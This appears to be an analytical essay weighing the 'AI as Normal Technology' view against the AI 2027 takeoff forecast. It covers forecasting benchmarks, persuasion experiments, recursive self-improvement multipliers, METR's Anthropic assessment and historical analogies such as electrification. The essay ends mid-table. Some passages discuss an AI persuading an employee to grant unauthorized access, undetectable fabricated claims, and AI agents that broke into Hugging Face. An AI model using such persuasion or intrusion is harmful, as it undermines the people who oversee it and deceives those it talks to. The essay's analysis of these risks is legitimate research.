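Forecasting shows what this means. Researchers often grade forecasters by the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome, counting an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better. Suppose that an event has a probability *p* given all the available evidence, and a forecaster says *q*. Her average score will be

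*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The first term is the irreducible error, which no forecaster with the same evidence can remove. The second term is the forecaster's own mistake. If an event has a 70% chance, a perfect forecaster scores 0.21 on average, while someone who says 80% scores 0.22. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that the second term is already small for good human teams, so even a superintelligence could improve on them only slightly.

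Based on this argument, "AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at geopolitical forecasting or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. Confidence in both predictions is highest when the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools.

Alexander argues against a limit at the human level partly because people differ so much in ability. The best person in a village of a hundred will lose to the best person in a city of a million, who will lose to the best in the world. He also argues that methods improve. In 1980, professional pundits might have seemed the best possible forecasters. Since then, the psychologist Philip Tetlock has identified "superforecasters", ordinary people with unusually good records, and websites such as Metaculus now combine many people's forecasts into better ones. Alexander concedes that forecasting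 is a good example for Narayanan and Kapoor to use, because it is probably nearer to its limit than most things.

He also argues that there is no reason evolution would have given people the best possible Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in the AI as Normal Technology guide that this misses their point, because they think human ability comes from tools, including AI, rather than being determined by biology. Better polls lower the error that forecasters can't avoid, and AI research may improve human forecasters as well as AI ones. The two sides therefore agree that human performance will keep rising. Narayanan and Kapoor hypothesize that forecasting, unlike chess, doesn't benefit from enormous amounts of computation, so a trained team with fairly simple software can forecast almost as well as is possible.

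This reply makes their prediction more plausible but harder to test. If a forecaster may use the best available AI, she can copy its answer and never do worse than the AI. The words "simple automated tools" seem to rule out such copying, and without them the prediction would be nearly impossible to refute.

### AI against superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI models with superforecasters. In October 2025, superforecasters had an average difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081, while the best model, GPT-4.5, had 0.101. The institute extrapolated that AI would match superforecasters in late 2026. These figures predate all of the leading models of 2026, so they are not a reliable guide to the present gap. The benchmark also covers both politics and other subjects, such as share prices, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction covers only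 geopolitics.

An AI system has also won one of Metaculus's seasonal cups, in which members of the public compete to forecast current events. The win would have surprised many people in 2025, but a single tournament is weak evidence of superior skill. On 50 unrelated questions, the forecaster above who says 80% whenever the true probability is 70% would still beat a perfect forecaster about 22% of the time. The perfect forecaster would need roughly 230 questions to have a 95% chance of beating her. In a large field, the winner is also likely to have had some luck.

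Kapoor and Narayanan make a similar point about rare events. They imagine one perfect forecaster and another who is perfect except for never giving a probability below 1%. Under one common scoring rule, each would have to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts before the better one had a 95% chance of being ahead. An AI's success with ordinary political questions would therefore be very weak evidence of its skill at predicting catastrophes.

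Neither result refutes the prediction as Narayanan and Kapoor worded it. An AI that matched superforecasters wouldn't meaningfully outperform them, and a cup for individual members of the public doesn't test AI against a trained team with software. But the results count against the view that AI would stay well below good human forecasters. If, as both sides suspect, forecasts can't get much more accurate than those of the best humans, AI could overtake them without making much practical difference.

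### AI against debaters and canvassers

The evidence on persuasion is much better. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations between October 2025 and May 2026. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with either a person or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell participants which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

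The researchers tried hard to find and prepare strong human persuaders. They held a tournament among 1,154 online workers to find the most persuasive. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the topics, paid them for about eight hours of research and offered prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, which showed them what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations.

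| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament's best performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

No human persuader in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI average. Among people who opposed the proposal at first, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

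The AI seems to have won through speed. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, whereas debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero. It also made fewer factual claims per conversation, about 12 instead of 37, and across all the groups this number correlated closely with persuasiveness. Word for word, then, the AI argued about as well as a very good debater. Narayanan and Kapoor had contrasted forecasting with chess, where computing speed gives AI a decisive advantage, but speed also mattered a great deal in written persuasion.

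In the fourth experiment, 18 professional fundraisers competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to raise money for Save the Children, a charity their firm had spent several years collecting for. Each person they talked to could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence, more than three times the fundraisers' increase of about 7 pence.

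The results test some parts of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction better than others. The opponents were trained, and the AI's lead over them was large enough to call meaningful. But the opponents argued alone and without software to help them, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor are most confident about teams with tools. The first three experiments measured opinions, not actions. Giving to charity is an action and costs the giver money, but few people would say that donating 21 pence to a cause they have just come to care about goes against their interests. A direct test would require persuading people to do something that harms them, such as falling for a scam, and an ethics committee would be unlikely to allow that with real losses.

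The results therefore don't contradict the prediction as worded, but they make the reasoning behind it look much weaker. If people were close to the limit of what persuasion can achieve, 43 coached debaters should not have trailed the AI by four points. Some details also bear on self-interest, because they would help someone talk a person into a bad decision. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people were almost entirely unable to tell when their partner was making things up.

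The effects mostly faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision about four and a half months later. All the conversations were between strangers, in text, with paid volunteers, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that human persuaders may do better face to face or with someone who already trusts them.

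The fading of persuasion matters a lot for an election campaign, which needs voters to stay persuaded until polling day. It matters much less for human control of AI, which is what made Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion important. An AI could gain unauthorized access by persuading one employee once, even if the employee regretted it a week later. An employee with clear rules and a colleague to consult should be harder to persuade than a stranger in a paid survey, but these experiments didn't test how much harder.

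## Can AI speed up its own development?

The transformative-AI view rests largely on recursive self-improvement. An AI that outperforms professional AI researchers might make the next AI better, unlike one that outperforms professional fundraisers. Experts disagree about how to characterise this process. *When AI Builds AI* describes a July 2025 workshop run by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. Some participants saw a potential source of major strategic surprise, while others saw AI's use in research as a "mundane extension of existing software tools".

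### The takeoff forecast behind AI 2027

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario, covers this loop. It estimates how long the scenario's company would take to reach superintelligence after its AI becomes a superhuman coder in March 2027. It assumes that the company gets no additional computing power (compute) for training and that all the improvement comes from software, meaning better algorithms and data, because a company can use a better algorithm almost at once but needs much longer to produce better chips in quantity.

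For each step, they estimate how many years human researchers would need to take it without AI. They also estimate the progress multiplier, which is how much faster software improves with AI's help than without it. With a multiplier of 5, the company makes five weeks' worth of progress every week.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Progress multiplier | Human-only time to next milestone | Calendar time to next milestone |
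|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The coding in AI research, as well as the best human coder but faster and cheaply | 5 | 4 years | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | All of AI research, as well as the best human researcher but faster and cheaply | 25 | 19 years | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human | 250 | 95 years | 0.16 years |
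| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, vastly better than the best human | 2,000 | | |

The times are medians, but Kokotajlo and Lifland also give a 15% chance that the first step takes no time because the superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher.

The human-only times grow because research has diminishing returns. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume for simplicity that ten years of research produces an AI as good as the company's median researcher. In their central case, matching its best researcher takes five more years, which increases the total by half. They define the next jump as twice as large, so the total must grow by half twice more, from 15 years to about 34, which takes another 19 years.

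The multiplier then shortens these times. Suppose it rises by a constant percentage with each year's worth of progress, from *m*₁ at one milestone to *m*₂ at the next. A step that would take people *H* years then takes

*H* × (1/*m*₁ − 1/*m*₂) / ln(*m*₂/*m*₁)

calendar years. For the second step this is 19 × (1/25 − 1/250) / ln 10, or about 0.3, so the company does nineteen years of work in under four months. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median for the whole journey from superhuman coder to superintelligence is about a year.

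The multiplier grows at least as fast as the difficulty, so the steps don't get longer. Each step in the table is about five times as hard for people as the one before, while the multiplier rises fivefold, then tenfold, then eightfold. If the multiplier only doubled at each milestone, from 5 to 10, 20 and 40, AI would still be improving itself, but the same three steps would take progressively longer, at about seven months, sixteen months and three and a half years.

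The multipliers therefore matter a great deal, but there is little evidence for them. Kokotajlo and Lifland based the figure of 25 partly on a survey of five current or former employees of leading AI companies. Respondents estimated how fast AI would progress if everyone at their company had 30 AI copies, each working 30 times as fast. Their answers averaged about 5 times the current pace. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled this to convert it from overall progress to software progress, then multiplied it by 2.5 because the AI researchers would all be as good as the company's best. They also tried multiplying many separate speed-ups together, which gave 417, but set that result aside as too high. They had used much the same method to get the superhuman coder's multiplier of 5, and they acknowledge that this is a reason to lower it.

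Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% interval for the date of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100, and they later added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment.

### The bottleneck formula

Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that a superhuman coder would make coding about a hundred times faster, but they expect research as a whole to go only five times faster. Researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run, discuss the results and decide what to try next. Computer engineers describe this kind of limit with a formula called Amdahl's law. If a share *p* of the work goes *s* times faster and the rest goes at its old speed, then

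overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Suppose AI does 80% of research work ten times faster. That part now takes 8% of the original time and the rest still takes 20%, so a project takes 28% as long and research goes about 3.6 times faster. If the AI's speed doubles again, the overall speed-up rises only to about 4.2. It can't exceed 5, because the remaining 20% of the work would take just as long even if the AI were infinitely fast.

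The formula treats *p* as fixed, but a laboratory can reorganise its work to wait less. Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest that, once writing code takes almost no time, the laboratory could give all its chips to the most promising project, because that team's next experiment would always be ready. It could also run smaller experiments, catch bugs before they ruin a run, and stop a run as soon as the answer was clear. Kokotajlo and Lifland get their multiplier of 5 by combining estimates of these gains.

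The later multipliers are much harder to reach. For research to go 25 times faster, the part that AI doesn't speed up can take at most 4% of the original time, and for it to go 2,000 times faster, at most 0.05%. With a fixed supply of chips, it is hard to see how the time spent running experiments could shrink that much.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's answer is research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run. An AI with better taste would need fewer experiments to learn the same thing, so it would save waiting time as well as thinking time. They asked eight friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as its best researcher rather than its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times, and Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute a factor of 3.25 to the choice of experiments. They also think AI could eventually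 choose experiments at least 1,000 times better than the best people do. The survey is some evidence that taste varies among people, but it didn't measure how far taste can improve beyond the best of them. The dispute about a human ceiling therefore also applies to research taste, the skill on which the takeoff forecast most depends.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's two doubts

The *AI 2027* team thinks *p* in the formula can reach 1. They expect AI to take over every part of research, including the choice of experiments. Narayanan and Kapoor accept in their AI Snake Oil essay that AI already automates a significant portion of AI research, but they think *p* can't reach 1 because several bottlenecks would remain, including compute and its cost, data that developers can get only by dealing with people or the physical world, and researchers' tendency to follow one another.

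The need for real-world data seems more likely to delay the end of the takeoff than the beginning. A laboratory can do most AI research on its own computers, so it might build a superhuman AI researcher without learning much about hospitals or courts. Building an AI that is vastly better than people at every cognitive task would be harder without that knowledge.

On herding, Narayanan and Kapoor cite Johan Chu and James Evans's study of over a billion citations in 241 subjects, which found that new ideas displace old ones less easily in fields that publish more papers. The number of AI papers doubles in less than two years, yet the transformer has dominated the field for most of a decade. AI researchers might therefore produce far more papers without more breakthroughs. Alexander agrees in the AI Futures Project reply that this is a possible risk for AI research, as for everything else. The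 takeoff forecast includes a version of it. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect thousands of copies of one AI to share the same blind spots, which they think could make research anywhere from slightly slower to almost four times slower.

The second doubt concerns innovation and diffusion, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect to continue at human speed even if AI methods improve without limit. By the same formula, if invention took a fifth of the time between a new idea and its effects on the economy, making invention instant would speed up the whole process only 1.25 times.

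They also predict that AI research will be automated gradually, without a "singular, discontinuous moment" at which AI starts to improve itself. Alexander replies that his side's model has no discontinuities either, only curves that grow very fast. He compares them to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is barely higher than the point a millimetre away, but "you still wouldn't want to ski down it". This is a good reply, because in the takeoff forecast the multiplier never jumps, yet AI goes from superhuman coding to superintelligence in about a year. Both views are therefore compatible with gradual progress, but they disagree about how fast it will become.

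Narayanan and Kapoor admit they could be wrong about the bottlenecks, and they want early warning systems for recursive self-improvement. In September 2025, they still wrote in the AI as Normal Technology guide that the field was "nowhere close" to it, and that there were many more unsolved research problems than they had previously realised.

### What the laboratories report about themselves

Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures on how much of its research is done by AI. Raj describes its index in *AI is now building AI*. The index rates each kind of research task from 0, where AI isn't involved, to 5, where AI works alone. At level 3, AI "collaborates" by doing large chunks of the work under close human direction. At level 4, it "leads" by completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and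 development, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, but none was at level 5. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, level 5 would require an AI to find a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy the solution.

The ratings come from Claude itself. 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and grouped them into 542 categories. Claude investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level. A model may overestimate or underestimate its own contribution, and outsiders can't check the records.

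The index also measures who does the work rather than how fast it gets done. If Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else went at the old pace, research would go only about 1.35 times faster. But if AI made 90% of the work 2.25 times faster, the overall pace would double. The tasks people and AI do together may therefore matter more than the headline figure.

People now seem to be a large part of the bottleneck at Anthropic. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint, which Anthropic describes as a case of Amdahl's law. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that in an internal study from October, AI agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for a person to respond. The share of interactive sessions devoted to setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10%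 in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect people to become the slow part, while *AI 2027* implies that the company would start removing them from the process.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI says it is "making strong progress" towards its goal of an AI researcher that could advance deep learning and alignment by March 2028. That would be a year after the superhuman coder arrives in the scenario.

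Estimates of how much AI speeds up researchers vary widely. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, points out that coding is only part of the job, but calculates from several standard economic models that coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's output, if the new code is as good and concise as the old. Others at METR disagree. Staff surveys may be even less reliable. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and framing, and noted that people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions.

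### An outside estimate of the pace

In November 2026, METR published the first detailed outside assessment of whether Anthropic's use of AI makes its models improve faster. METR's staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that by October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025.

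Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, which has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thinks the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it.

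Anthropic's own earlier estimates fell short of a doubling. Zvi Mowshowitz recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that they were at least 1.5 times for Claude Opus 5.5 and 1.7 times for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure was higher than the Haiku estimate because METR included models that Anthropic hasn't released. Mowshowitz concedes that a sceptic who saw only public models could have argued that there was one jump in spring 2026 and no lasting change of pace.

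METR's figure covers overall progress, so it must be converted before it can be compared with the multipliers in *AI 2027*, which cover only software. Kokotajlo and Lifland think about half of recent progress came from training compute. If that half continued at its old rate while the overall pace doubled, the pace of software progress must have roughly tripled. In the scenario, AI triples the pace of algorithmic progress in January 2027, so Anthropic would be a few months ahead of the scenario, which is also Mowshowitz's reading. But METR's plausible range of 1.3 to 3 converts to about 1.6 to 5. The low end is close to OpenBrain's multiplier in early 2026 in the scenario, and the high end equals the multiplier for a superhuman coder.

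Even the lower part of this range matters for the *AI 2027* team, which had become more cautious. In the Second Thoughts exchange, Kokotajlo said the team had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025, so its new estimate for the end of 2025 was close to its original estimate for the start of the scenario. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the team's previous model, in significant part because the team expected smaller speed-ups before that point. If METR is right, this reason for the later date is now weaker.

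Several things cast doubt on the doubling. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, on which AI improves fastest. Progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR gets only 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. However, The Indian Express reports that staff who used the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive. METR considers this very weak evidence, partly because it came from quick, informal polls.

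A doubling also doesn't show that the loop sustains itself. If AI permanently made research twice as fast, progress would speed up once and then continue at the new rate. Recursive self-improvement requires each gain to make the next one come sooner, as in the takeoff forecast. METR found that researchers were advancing mainly with AI's assistance, though it saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Under the bottleneck formula, the part of research that still depends on people would have to shrink almost to nothing within that year, and the August index had no work at the fully autonomous level.

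METR looked for the bottlenecks that Narayanan and Kapoor predict. It saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next twelve months, but its understanding changed several times during the assessment and it isn't confident in this conclusion. Outsiders can't settle the matter by reading the evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz notes that the redacted material included the analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing what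 drives the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster.

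## How do the codings lead to opposite historical analogies?

If AI is hard to spread and stays under human control, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, it most resembles electricity. If it will soon act alone and improve itself, as *AI 2027* predicts, no earlier machine resembles it much. People who hold that view compare it instead to events such as the arrival of a more capable species or the first weeks of a pandemic.

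### Forty years of electric motors

Much of the argument from electricity goes back to the economic historian Paul David. In 1990, economists were puzzled that productivity was growing slowly even though computers had spread widely. In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, David (1990) pointed out that the same thing had happened with electricity. An observer in 1899 might have said that dynamos, which generate electricity, were "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Electricity then lit only 3% of American homes and drove less than 5% of factory machinery, and it took two more decades to reach half.

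The way steam-powered factories worked helps explain the delay. One engine turned long shafts hung from the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion to the machines. The machines therefore had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, whatever order the work required. All the shafts turned all day, even if only a few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory.

According to Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, a factory probably first used electricity to drive machinery in 1883. Frank Sprague introduced the first reliable motors of more than one horsepower in 1885. In 1889, electric motors still supplied about a quarter of 1% of the power that drove American factory machinery. Most owners who bought a motor put it where the steam engine had been. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms through the existing shafts.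 In a large factory, replacing the steam engine often didn't save money, because big steam engines were fairly efficient and the young electric utilities couldn't supply much power cheaply.

Owners then tried several motors, each turning a short shaft for its own group of machines. The large gains came when they gave every machine its own motor and got rid of the shafts. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, so materials moved in one direction through the building. They could also build on a single floor with lighter walls, because the ceiling no longer had to carry heavy equipment. And they could rearrange one department without stopping the others.

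American manufacturers made this change mainly in the 1920s, as David and Wright (2003) explain in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*. Electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929. For about three decades before 1919, manufacturing output had grown by less than 1% a year relative to the capital and labour used to produce it. Between 1919 and 1929, it grew by more than 5% a year on the same measure. According to figures in Devine, factories produced 64% more in 1929 than in 1919, while their staff worked 5% fewer hours. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause.

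### How much of the delay was due to electricity?

David and Wright attribute the surge to several developments coming together, including electricity. Many owners kept their old factories because they still worked and replacing them would have lost money. Power became much cheaper only around the First World War, when utilities built large regional networks. The war and later legislation also ended mass immigration from Europe, which had brought more than a million people a year to the United States. By the early 1920s, an hour of industrial labour cost 50 to 70% more, relative to other prices, than it had ten years earlier. This gave employers a strong reason to use workers better, and the new factories let them do so.

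Other countries switched to electric power faster. Japanese cotton spinners were using electric motors by 1903, and by 1930 Japan's factories had electrified more completely than America's. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933 and caught up with the United States by the end of the decade. Both countries could copy what American engineers had learned through trial and error. The usual figure of forty years is therefore the delay in the country that went first, during a particular war and change in immigration law.

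Damron (2025), in *Gains from factory electrification*, uses reports that individual manufacturers in North Carolina sent to the state between 1905 and 1926. Over those years the share of cotton mills using electricity rose from 5% to 83%. Mills that electrified increased their output and productivity compared with mills that didn't. Damron gives three reasons why owners nevertheless waited. Some had invested in older equipment, especially water power. Partnerships and individual owners electrified less often than corporations did, probably because they found it harder to raise the money. And the grid was so limited that being near a hydroelectric plant made a mill more likely to electrify only if the plant was within 30 kilometres.

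Damron's results partly support each view. Owners who electrified did better than their competitors without waiting for the rest of the economy, much as Alexander expects of bold adopters. But the owners who held back had practical reasons, most of which a better motor wouldn't have removed. Damron also cites estimates that electrification accounts for a quarter to half of manufacturing productivity growth from 1919 to 1929, which leaves at least half to other causes.

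In *Technological Breakthroughs and Productivity Growth*, Edquist and Henrekson (2006) found a long lag between invention and faster productivity growth for steam power and information technology as well as electricity. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, from the newsletter Faster, Please!, extends David's argument to chatbots and adds that a new technology may even seem to hurt productivity at first, since firms spend time and money on learning before they produce more. David was more cautious, and wrote in an earlier version of his argument that the analogy between computers and electricity would have "many limitations" if people took it very literally (David, 1989).

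One such limitation is that an electric motor couldn't plan the factory that would make the best use of it. Engineers and managers had to do that, and it took them decades. If AI could work out how a hospital should reorganise around it, and persuade the staff, part of the delay would disappear. People who think AI will stay a tool have no reason to expect this, so they accept the comparison with electricity more readily than people who expect AI to become an autonomous worker.

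### A more capable species

The comparison furthest from electricity treats advanced AI as a new kind of creature. The novelist Vernor Vinge made it in a 1993 essay about a coming "Singularity", when machines would surpass people and improve themselves beyond control. Programmable Mutter quotes his claim that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool "than humans are the tools of rabbits or robins or chimpanzees". Vinge expected people to have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, by 2023.

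Alexander makes a more modest comparison in the AI Futures Project reply. He argues that nobody can say whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew, and anyone who missed this would make bad predictions about both Mozart and the shrew. If the world had only ever contained tree shrews and Mozart was due to arrive in a few years, Alexander thinks Mozart's intelligence would be the main thing to discuss. Narayanan and Kapoor think the important question is how much power AI has, not how intelligent it is.

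Like Alexander's jumbo jet, the tree shrew comparison shows that a difference can be too large for definitions to matter. But it gives little idea of how fast AI will have its effects, and it leaves out the important fact that people build AI. Tree shrews didn't build Mozart, and they couldn't test him, choose what he learned or decide which rooms he could enter. People can do all of this with an AI, at least to begin with, although the break-ins of 2026 show that they sometimes do it badly. So the comparison is useful mainly to someone who has already concluded that AI will be far more capable than people and that people won't control it.

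### Sudden changes in growth

Both sides appeal to the Industrial Revolution, but for different reasons. Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI treats the Industrial Revolution as one of two great breaks in human history, along with the start of farming. On this reading, it mainly shows that economic growth can jump to a much faster pace, and so might do so again. Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise how gradual the change was. They write in AI Snake Oil that growth during the Industrial Revolution averaged less than 3% a year, and that the miracle was that it continued for decades.

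A lasting change in the growth rate would matter a great deal even if no single year were dramatic. An economy growing 3% a year doubles in about 23 years and is 2.4 times as large after thirty. At 10%, it doubles in about seven years and is 17 times as large after thirty. Narayanan and Kapoor say AGI could "maybe" produce 10% growth, but they doubt it. The internet barely affected growth, and they expect the slowest sector to hold back the rest. They add that steam power alone was not enough for an industrial revolution, or the Roman Empire would have had one.

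Two such breaks are too few to estimate how often they happen or what reliably causes them, but they do show that the growth rate isn't fixed. A forecaster who compared AI only with electricity, computers and the internet would see no change that large, because all three arrived after the Industrial Revolution had begun.

Believers in fast progress also compare the present debate with the one between "growthers" and "base-raters" about COVID-19 in early 2020. Growthers extrapolated from how quickly infections were doubling, while base-raters looked at earlier outbreaks that had caused alarm and then faded. The two methods can give very different forecasts from the same data. If a disease has infected 100 people and the number doubles every three days, more than 100,000 will have caught it within a month. A base-rater who sees the same 100 cases might reasonably point to SARS, which health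 authorities contained in 2003 after about 8,000 known cases.

The growthers were right about COVID-19. But anyone who picks that outbreak as the precedent already knows how it ended, and a growther who had extrapolated from the first cases of SARS would have been badly wrong. COVID-19 does show that a base rate can fail when there is a good reason to expect rapid growth to continue. Epidemics grow by a well-understood mechanism, in which each infected person infects others until people change their behaviour or too few are left to infect. For AI, the equivalent mechanism would be self-improvement, and the two sides disagree about whether it will sustain itself.

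Infections also differ from AI capabilities in that each new infection is itself a harm, whereas a doubling of an AI's time horizon affects nobody outside the laboratory until someone uses the model or it escapes. This is Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between development and diffusion, and a growther about AI needs some reason to think the distinction won't hold.

### Nuclear weapons as an anti-analogy

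Narayanan and Kapoor call the atomic bomb an "anti-analogy" for AGI, though many people think of AGI as the goal of a race, as the bomb was for the Manhattan Project. In AI Snake Oil, they give two reasons why building the bomb was a real milestone. An explosion left no doubt that the scientists had succeeded, and the weapon had an immediate effect, helping to end the Second World War quickly and then changing relations between the great powers.

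Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect AGI to have a clear moment of arrival or immediate effects. After OpenAI released o3 in 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen said he had seen AGI, the business professor Ethan Mollick called it "jagged AGI", and others thought it was only slightly better than earlier models. By contrast, people don't disagree about whether a bomb has gone off. Even if everyone agreed that a company had built AGI, Narayanan and Kapoor think businesses would still need decades to put it to use.

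The choice of analogy affects policy. If AGI is like the bomb, the first country to build it may dominate the others, so governments have reason to race and to keep secrets. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that hundreds of thousands of people work on AI, mostly in private companies, and that their knowledge soon spreads. In 2025 they judged that Chinese companies were at most 6 to 12 months behind the leading American ones. They think a country will gain more by helping its firms and public services use AI well than by inventing it a few months earlier.

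The normal-technology view's point about observability is convincing but less comforting than its proponents suggest. A threshold that nobody can see may still be dangerous to cross, and people would have less warning than they had with the atomic bomb. The point about immediate effects applies to the wider economy but not to the AI laboratories, where *AI 2027* places the first effects.

Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, also reject the nuclear comparison, but they do so by listing ten similarities, such as catastrophic risk, military uses and arms races, and ten differences, such as AI's falling cost and its development by private firms. They conclude that the differences matter more. An inspector can notice a reactor or a shipment of fuel, but almost nothing can stop a model from spreading once its developer has released it openly. A country can also run a nuclear power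 station without the steps needed to make a bomb, whereas the same AI model might help one person design a medicine and another make a poison.

A plain count would have been a tie, so their verdict comes from how they weight the features. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on two features that aren't among the twenty: an unmistakable success and an immediate effect.

### Markets and bureaucracies

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi propose different precedents for AI: markets, bureaucracies and democracy. These are social technologies, meaning systematic ways of reorganising how people deal with one another. In their view, someone who asks a chatbot a question is dealing indirectly with the many people who wrote the text it was trained on.

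These systems all simplify. Farrell and Shalizi use the term "coarse-graining" for a summary that keeps only what seems important. Macaques do something like this when they signal submission. The signals give the troop a rough shared idea of who would beat whom, so no monkey has to remember every fight. Human societies need summaries on a much larger scale. Buyers can learn from a price how scarce something is without knowing the details, and a census condenses information about millions of people into a table that officials can use. A language model similarly condenses an enormous body of writing.

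Every summary leaves something out, and the people it leaves out may suffer. Farrell and Shalizi note that developers who train a model to do well on average accept worse results in rare situations, including those of small groups that rarely appear in the data. Officials have long made similar mistakes with standard forms and categories.

This approach also changes the reference class. In 2010, Shalizi wrote that the Singularity had already happened and that "we call it 'the industrial revolution'". Farrell, in Programmable Mutter, takes up this idea but thinks the process is still going on, with electrification, computers and AI as successive stages. If so, electricity is less an independent case to compare with AI than an earlier stage of the same process. Farrell also gives a more political reason for delay, which is that new technologies require social changes, and people fight over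 which changes to make and who should benefit. The change in American immigration law fits this explanation, since it helped to shape the factories of the 1920s and had little to do with motors.

Farrell and Shalizi don't offer a timetable, and their account is more useful for asking who will gain or lose from AI than how soon. It is weakest on autonomy. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) call it fundamentally misconceived to discuss large models as intelligent agents, which is harder to maintain after the attack on Hugging Face. Markets and bureaucracies can also do things that nobody in them wants, and Shalizi describes them as having a "drive" to expand, without any purpose or intelligence as we know it. But a bureaucracy acts through officials, any of whom might refuse an order, while the agents that broke into Hugging Face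 carried out the attack without any such people.

### A worked example with invented numbers

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the scores determine the analogy and the analogy determines the forecast. Suppose we score each technology from 0 to 1 on how much organisations must reorganise before they benefit from it and on how autonomous it is. We also give each past technology a lag, the number of years before it had large economic effects.

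| Past case | Reorganisation | Autonomy | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrification | 1 | 0 | 40 years |
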